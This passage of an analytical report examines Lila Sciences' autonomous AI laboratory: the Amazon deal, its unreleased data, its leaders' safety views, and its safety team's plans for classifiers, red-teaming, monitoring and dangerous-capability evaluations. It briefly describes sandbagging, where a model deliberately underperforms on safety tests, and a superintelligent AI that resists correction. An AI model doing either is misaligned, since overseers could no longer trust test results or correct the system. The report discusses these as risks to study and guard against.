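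Reports also differ slightly on who will own the discoveries. According to CFi.CN's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026), an AWS executive said that all results and intellectual property would belong to Amazon. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*, cites Reuters as saying that Amazon will own the discoveries "through a perpetual licence". Normally an owner can stop others from using an invention, while a licence only gives permission to use it.

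In its programme with Amazon, Lila seems to be giving up much of the value of any new material in return for fees and a well-known customer. One of Lila's investors had praised it as a factory for intellectual property, but the property from this programme will go mostly to Amazon. Lila might still benefit if it can train its models on the experiments, including the failed ones, but the coverage does not mention any such right.

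AWS also plans to let drug, chemical, energy and materials companies use Lila's technology in their own AWS accounts from the second half of 2027. Amazon therefore has a commercial interest in the programme's success and is a less neutral judge than an outside laboratory would be. But it would also lose money on a coolant that failed in its data centres, so it has good reason to test one properly. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon investit 100 M$ dans les laboratoires autonomes* (2026) pointed out that the size of the commitment does not measure scientific results, and that the programme has yet to produce discoveries that are reproducible and commercially useful.

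Lila's other customers are harder to identify. Lila said in an AWS profile that it was building scientific agents for "some of the world's most important scientific R&D companies", without naming them. The Latent Space summary mentions government research programmes as important partners in materials and chemistry.

### Whether the laboratory is as flexible as Lila wants

Many autonomous laboratories have succeeded by searching a space that people had already defined. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that existing self-driving laboratories "can only run the procedures they were built for". When AI proposes a new kind of experiment, engineers have to adapt the laboratory by hand. The group, which includes the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, has an interest in stressing this problem because it proposes a laboratory that designs and sets up its own equipment. But King, who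 has built robot scientists, also describes most laboratory automation as fixed and highly structured. A laboratory with five instruments may need five software interfaces and custom code to connect them.

Lila's best-known results mostly fit this pattern. In the catalyst work, people chose the goal and the AI varied the mixture of metals. In the mRNA work, it varied the sequence and measured how long the molecule lasted. Both searches were too large to do by hand, and a good answer to either could be very valuable. But these results don't show that the AI can decide for itself what kind of experiment a new question needs.

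The CAR-T project is a better example of flexibility, because it combined RNA design, delivery particles, cell biology and animal studies. The human contribution is also clearest in this project, where the chief executive asked the question and three scientists took the work from cell culture to primates.

Beam responds to this criticism by saying that Lila puts flexibility first. In the Latent Space interview, he compared adding an instrument to the laboratory to plugging a new card into a computer. When asked if this worked across both biology and materials, he said, "Increasingly, but not totally yet." Lila has had to build some of its own instruments for materials because few suitable ones existed.

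He also offered some evidence, saying that in tests on gene editing and on protocols for getting cells to make a protein, Lila's system got about 80% right on the first attempt, while people got 0%. This kind of result would answer Bai and colleagues, since writing a protocol is a step towards running a new experiment. But Beam mentioned it only in passing, without saying how many tasks there were, how Lila scored them or who the people were. If they were trained biologists, a score of zero would suggest a very hard test or a very strict scoring rule.

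Lila's newest factory, a 270,000-square-foot building in Alewife, Massachusetts, should provide a better test. In August 2026 Lila wrote that its model and laboratory "will operate as a single closed-loop system" there, day and night. The future tense suggests that the mRNA and CAR-T results came from a less integrated setup.

Another critic thinks companies like Lila invest too little in experiments. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Lila and its rivals believe data are the bottleneck, yet advertise too many jobs for machine-learning engineers compared with experimental scientists. Job advertisements are weak evidence for this, because they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs. Lila's spending on laboratories is also evidence against the criticism.

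The post makes a stronger point about GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that announced hundreds of thousands of new materials in 2023. The writer knew of no new material that had emerged from it. GNoME relied on computer predictions, whereas Lila makes and measures its materials, so the comparison is partly in Lila's favour. But the number of candidates is a poor guide to how many will ever be useful, and that applies to the 950,000 mRNA sequences as well.

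### Results that outsiders cannot check

Outside scientists could resolve many of these doubts if they had the data. For the CAR-T study, they would need the mRNA sequences, the doses and the readings from each animal. For the catalyst, a recipe and a sample might be enough. Lila has commercial reasons to withhold these details, since publishing a sequence before filing a patent can destroy the right to patent it. Many biotechnology companies do the same. But a patent application would eventually make the design public, so protecting a patent is a better reason for delay than for permanent secrecy.

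Some of Lila's researchers do publish. Huerta and colleagues, two of whom work at Lila, warned in September 2026 against black-box commercial services, which give customers an answer without showing how the system reached it. A chemist who receives the name of a promising catalyst from such a service cannot tell whether the search was thorough or whether a faulty instrument produced the result.

The warning could apply to the service that AWS plans to sell. Le Monde Informatique noted that AWS will have to keep each customer's research data separate, because much of the work will concern confidential materials and processes. That separation will make it harder for anyone but the customer to find an error, and it is not yet clear how much of the model's work customers themselves will be able to inspect.

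Lila has the records that an outside check would require. Beam said that the data from its experiments are "visible, transparent, stored" so that they can go back into the model. Gómez-Bombarelli wants AI science held to the usual scientific standard, and Lila could start by releasing the CAR-T readings for each animal without disclosing anything about its model.

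## What Lila's leaders say and do about risk

The word "superintelligence" has a long history in debates about AI risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Much of the worry about superintelligence comes from that breadth. An AI that surpassed people in strategy, persuasion and programming as well as science might resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it.

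Von Maltzahn's definition is narrower than Bostrom's. He told Brodsky that the AI has to work "beyond human intelligence", but only in carrying out the steps of the scientific method. An AI could meet this definition without being able to run a company or win an election. It would also only have to be better than people, whereas Bostrom's would have to be far better. Lila's definition is demanding in one respect, because an AI that proposed brilliant hypotheses but misread the results would fail it.

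### Whether a narrower aim is safer

Church thinks AI for science has a more appealing ratio of benefit to risk than artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When Lifespan Research Institute's interviewer pointed out that Lila was pursuing superintelligence, he answered, "Scientific, not general superintelligence." He said a group of people with total power, infinite resources and no guidance might "go rogue", and that an alien intelligence would be more likely to. Lila is not asking its AI to consider whether humans are "the best thing or not", which Church called a dangerous question for a new intelligence.

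This argument has some merit. A chess program beats every human at chess and threatens nobody, because it can only play chess. If Lila's AI only ever chose metal mixtures for catalysts, its mistakes would mostly waste samples. Lila also owns the instruments the AI works through, so the company can switch them off.

But science is much broader than chess. To do every step of the scientific method, an AI has to read, plan, write code, use tools and give instructions to people. Lila starts from a general language model, and Beam thinks the model's breadth makes it better at science. He told Latent Space that coding models had improved because they had also been trained on Shakespeare and carnitas recipes. Church describes a more divided system, with a separate model for each scientific field and a language model that people use to communicate with it. If Beam's account is closer to the truth,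 Lila's AI may have abilities beyond those the company uses for its narrow aim.

A narrow aim also does little to prevent misuse. Someone who wanted to cause harm with biology would only need an AI that was good at biology. AI research is itself a science, so an AI that met von Maltzahn's definition could presumably help to design its own successors.

The narrower aim therefore gives some reason to worry less about an AI that seeks power, but much less reason to relax about misuse and accidents. Lila's safety team seems to take a similar view. In a job notice titled *Scientist/Sr. Scientist, AI Safety*, the company says it is preparing for "risks from scientific superintelligence" and wants to test its models for abilities such as persuasion and deception. This suggests Lila is not sure its models are narrow, since it would otherwise have little reason to test for either.

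### What the leaders have promised

In the launch letter, von Maltzahn called it essential that Lila pursue its mission "ethically, safely, and responsibly", but he did not explain how. The letter listed information security among the team's skills. None of the fifteen executives it named had safety in their title.

He was a little more specific with Brodsky, saying that AI-generated discoveries "don't go straight into the world" but first go through "rigorous validation". Validation should protect people who later take a drug or work with a new material, but it would come too late to prevent a laboratory accident, and a thief who wanted to misuse a discovery would skip it. Validation also tends to focus on whether a product works, so a dangerous product that works well could pass.

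In the same article, Payel Das, a research scientist at IBM, warned that AI models could come up with unsafe materials on their own or because a malicious person steered them. She wants audits of how developers build and release models, checks on users' intentions, and limits on access to AI-generated discoveries. These measures would take effect earlier than the validation von Maltzahn described.

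For Church, acting responsibly means keeping the focus narrow, being transparent and making software that can explain why it does things. When the interviewer asked if he would prefer a weaker AI that people could understand or a stronger one that they could not, he leaned "pretty heavily" towards the first, partly for practical reasons. Scientists, engineers and drug regulators like to know how something works, and he thinks black boxes often lead to false results and dead ends. The interviewer objected that companies in a race may not have time to look inside their models. Church called this fair but suggested that the people who understand mechanisms might also reach the goal faster.

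Lila will find that standard hard to meet, given that its chief technology officer calls a model's written reasoning an unreliable narrator. More experiments can help with part of the problem. If a model suggests a good catalyst, chemists can work out how the catalyst functions without knowing why the model chose it. That may satisfy a regulator, but it would not show whether the model reached its suggestion in a way that would be dangerous in another experiment.

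Church also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, released in July 2025. The signatories wrote that AI could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology and increase the harm they could do. They thought a biological agent more dangerous than anything in nature could become feasible within a few years if developers did not build sufficient guardrails.

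One passage describes AI agents, much like Lila's systems, that generate hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data, and that are starting to connect to laboratory robots. The signatories wrote that without careful oversight, these agents might pursue scientific advances "in unexpected ways" and accidentally increase the risks. They called for governance and technical guardrails but did not ask anyone to stop the research.

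Church signed as a member of Harvard's Wyss Institute, and the list gives affiliations for identification only. It includes employees of Anthropic and Twist Bioscience, but nobody is listed as affiliated with Lila. His signature is good evidence that Lila's chief scientist takes the risks of such systems seriously, but it does not commit the company to anything.

### The safety team

By the spring of 2025, Lila was looking for someone to lead its safety work. The advertisement, Lila Sciences' *AI Safety Lead*, came down on April 30, about seven weeks after the launch, because Lila had either filled the post or withdrawn it. In January 2026 the company was still recruiting people whose first task would be to "build and implement a bespoke safety strategy", according to Lila Sciences' *Research Scientist I/II, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences* (2026). By then Lila had raised $550 million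 and its AI was already choosing experiments, subject to staff approval, so its safety strategy was probably behind its laboratory work.

The plan itself is fairly detailed. In Lila Sciences' *Staff / Principal Engineer, Technical Mitigations Research*, the company lists several safeguards that it wants to build:

- further training that makes the models safer
- classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests so that the system can refuse them
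- automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the system to find its weak points
- monitoring of the system in use

Lila wants to detect and block unsafe outputs from the physical laboratory as well as unsafe text. Its longer-term research agenda includes "oversight of superintelligent scientific systems", an unsolved problem.

Another job involves threat modelling, or working out who or what could cause harm and how. The person hired would consult experts inside and outside the company and study how Lila's tools might combine with other companies' general models, according to Lila Sciences' *Senior/ Principal Research Scientist, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences*. This is sensible because a tool that seems harmless alone may be more dangerous when combined with another. The job pays up to $384,000 a year, so Lila appears to want experienced people.

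The team's authority is less clear. Lila Sciences' *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* places the manager who would coordinate the safety work in the company's AI research team. Beam was head of AI research at the launch, so the people who test the models may report to the person responsible for improving them. This gives safety staff early access to new models, but the person they report to would also have reason to want those models in use quickly. The programme manager would have to hold other teams to account "without relying on direct authority". None of these notices names the head of the safety team or describes a power to stop an experiment or delay a release.

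In July 2026 one of Lila's two guests told Latent Space that the company had taken safety and security seriously from the beginning and had a strong, growing team. He compared Lila's protocols to the "uplift" tests that developers run on language models, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. An automated summary of the episode describes the discussion as mostly about ordinary laboratory safety, such as preventing chemical overflows, rather than malicious behaviour by the AI. A laboratory needs protection against both, and experience with one does not prepare it for the other.

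### Tests for dangers that nobody has seen

David Peinador Veiga's mentor page for the MATS research fellowship gives the clearest account of what the team is working on. He leads the design of Lila's tests for dangerous capabilities. He previously developed biosafety tests that Anthropic and Meta used in the safety reports for some of their models, so he knows how larger AI companies approach the problem.

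A typical test of a model's dangerous knowledge uses questions with known answers, so experts can mark the replies and judge how much the model would help someone with bad intentions. This stops working when the model produces new science, because nobody yet knows the right answers. Lila's team is concentrating on biology and chemistry, where a wrong judgment could do the most harm.

Filters have the same weakness. A filter can compare a request with a list of known dangerous substances and their close variants, but Lila wants its AI to find substances that are on no list. A project may also look harmless at the start and lead somewhere harmful. Peinador Veiga suggests that software could detect when a model has moved beyond what it learned in training and trigger extra checks. That could help, but Lila built its laboratory to go beyond existing knowledge, so the software might trigger checks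 constantly. It would have to distinguish what is hazardous from what is only new, which is much harder than detecting novelty.

He also proposes research on whether to monitor an agent's intermediate steps or only its final answer. For a chatbot, checking the answer before the user sees it may be enough. In an autonomous laboratory, an intermediate step can be a physical experiment, which the robots will have finished before the agent writes its final report. There is a good case for checking each step before it reaches the instruments, even if this slows the research.

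A reassuring test result can also be wrong. Peinador Veiga lists several reasons, including bugs in the tools and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Suppose a model fails nine out of ten dangerous tasks, but six of those failures came from a broken software connection. The model then failed only three of the four tasks it could attempt, and nobody knows how it would have done on the other six.

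Research fellows working with Peinador Veiga are unlikely to have access to Lila's internal infrastructure and can build on open-source tools instead. Their results could be useful to the whole field but would not show how safe Lila's own laboratory is.

### Experiments that outpace human review

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, that verifying a discovery had become harder than producing one. Safety review has a similar problem. In a hypothetical example, if a laboratory ran 10,000 experiments a day and a person needed five minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 833 hours, or the full working day of about 104 people. If software picked out the riskiest 1%, one person could almost keep up, but safety would depend on the software being right about the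 other 9,900.

The roadmap proposes a sensible rule for deciding what people should review. An agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should increase only with auditable evidence of its reliability. By this rule, Lila can easily defend letting its AI choose catalyst mixtures without approval, since a bad choice usually wastes only one well on a plate. An experiment with a living organism or a toxic compound would need more supervision.

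Lila's staff stopped signing off on the AI's choices after its odder suggestions began to turn out well. Those results are stronger evidence that the AI is useful than that it is safe, because a model with an excellent record in catalysts can still propose a hazardous biology experiment. Outsiders also have little evidence to audit. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite Lila among well-funded efforts that have released little peer-reviewed validation.

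Ordinary accidents are probably a more immediate concern than an AI with plans of its own. According to Latent Space, one Lila model swore at a scientist who kept asking it to redo the layout of a plate. A model that swears or repeats itself on a screen is only a nuisance, but in a laboratory, a repeated instruction could make a robot repeat a physical action, such as adding a liquid. Simple limits on volume and temperature would prevent many such accidents, regardless of the model's reasoning. The roadmap also recommends checking high-consequence actions against measurements that the agent does not control. For example, a gas sensor could shut down an instrument without going through the AI.

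Old equipment also creates a security problem. Latent Space reports that Lila has used image-reading AI models to operate machines running Windows 95, which Microsoft stopped supporting more than twenty years ago. An intruder who reached such a machine could probably take control of it easily. Lila can reduce the danger by isolating its old machines from the internet, but they still have to communicate with the software that runs the laboratory.

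### Outside customers and voluntary rules

The risk of misuse will grow as more outsiders use the platform. Lila wants partners to run whole research programmes on it with almost no staff of their own, and Amazon's cloud division plans to offer Lila's technology to its own customers. Unlike a laboratory that works only for its own scientists, Lila will have to find out who is requesting each experiment.

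Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots run it in another. They cite a proposal for commercial laboratories to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and to form a security consortium like the one gene synthesis companies already have. Screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment is currently largely voluntary. They write that current biosecurity policy does not address the risk that automation will let non-experts run sophisticated experiments.

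Responsibility for an accident would be hard to assign because a customer might supply the goal, Lila's model might design the experiment, and another company's software might pass on the instructions. Even if a contract settled who pays, it would not establish who should have stopped the experiment. The roadmap treats liability for failures that cross institutions as an open question.

Owning the laboratory gives Lila more control over its use than a developer has over a model that anyone can download. Lila can turn away a customer, inspect a request, halt a run and record what happened. It already stores detailed data from its experiments to train its models, and its safety staff could use the same data to investigate an accident or a suspicious request.
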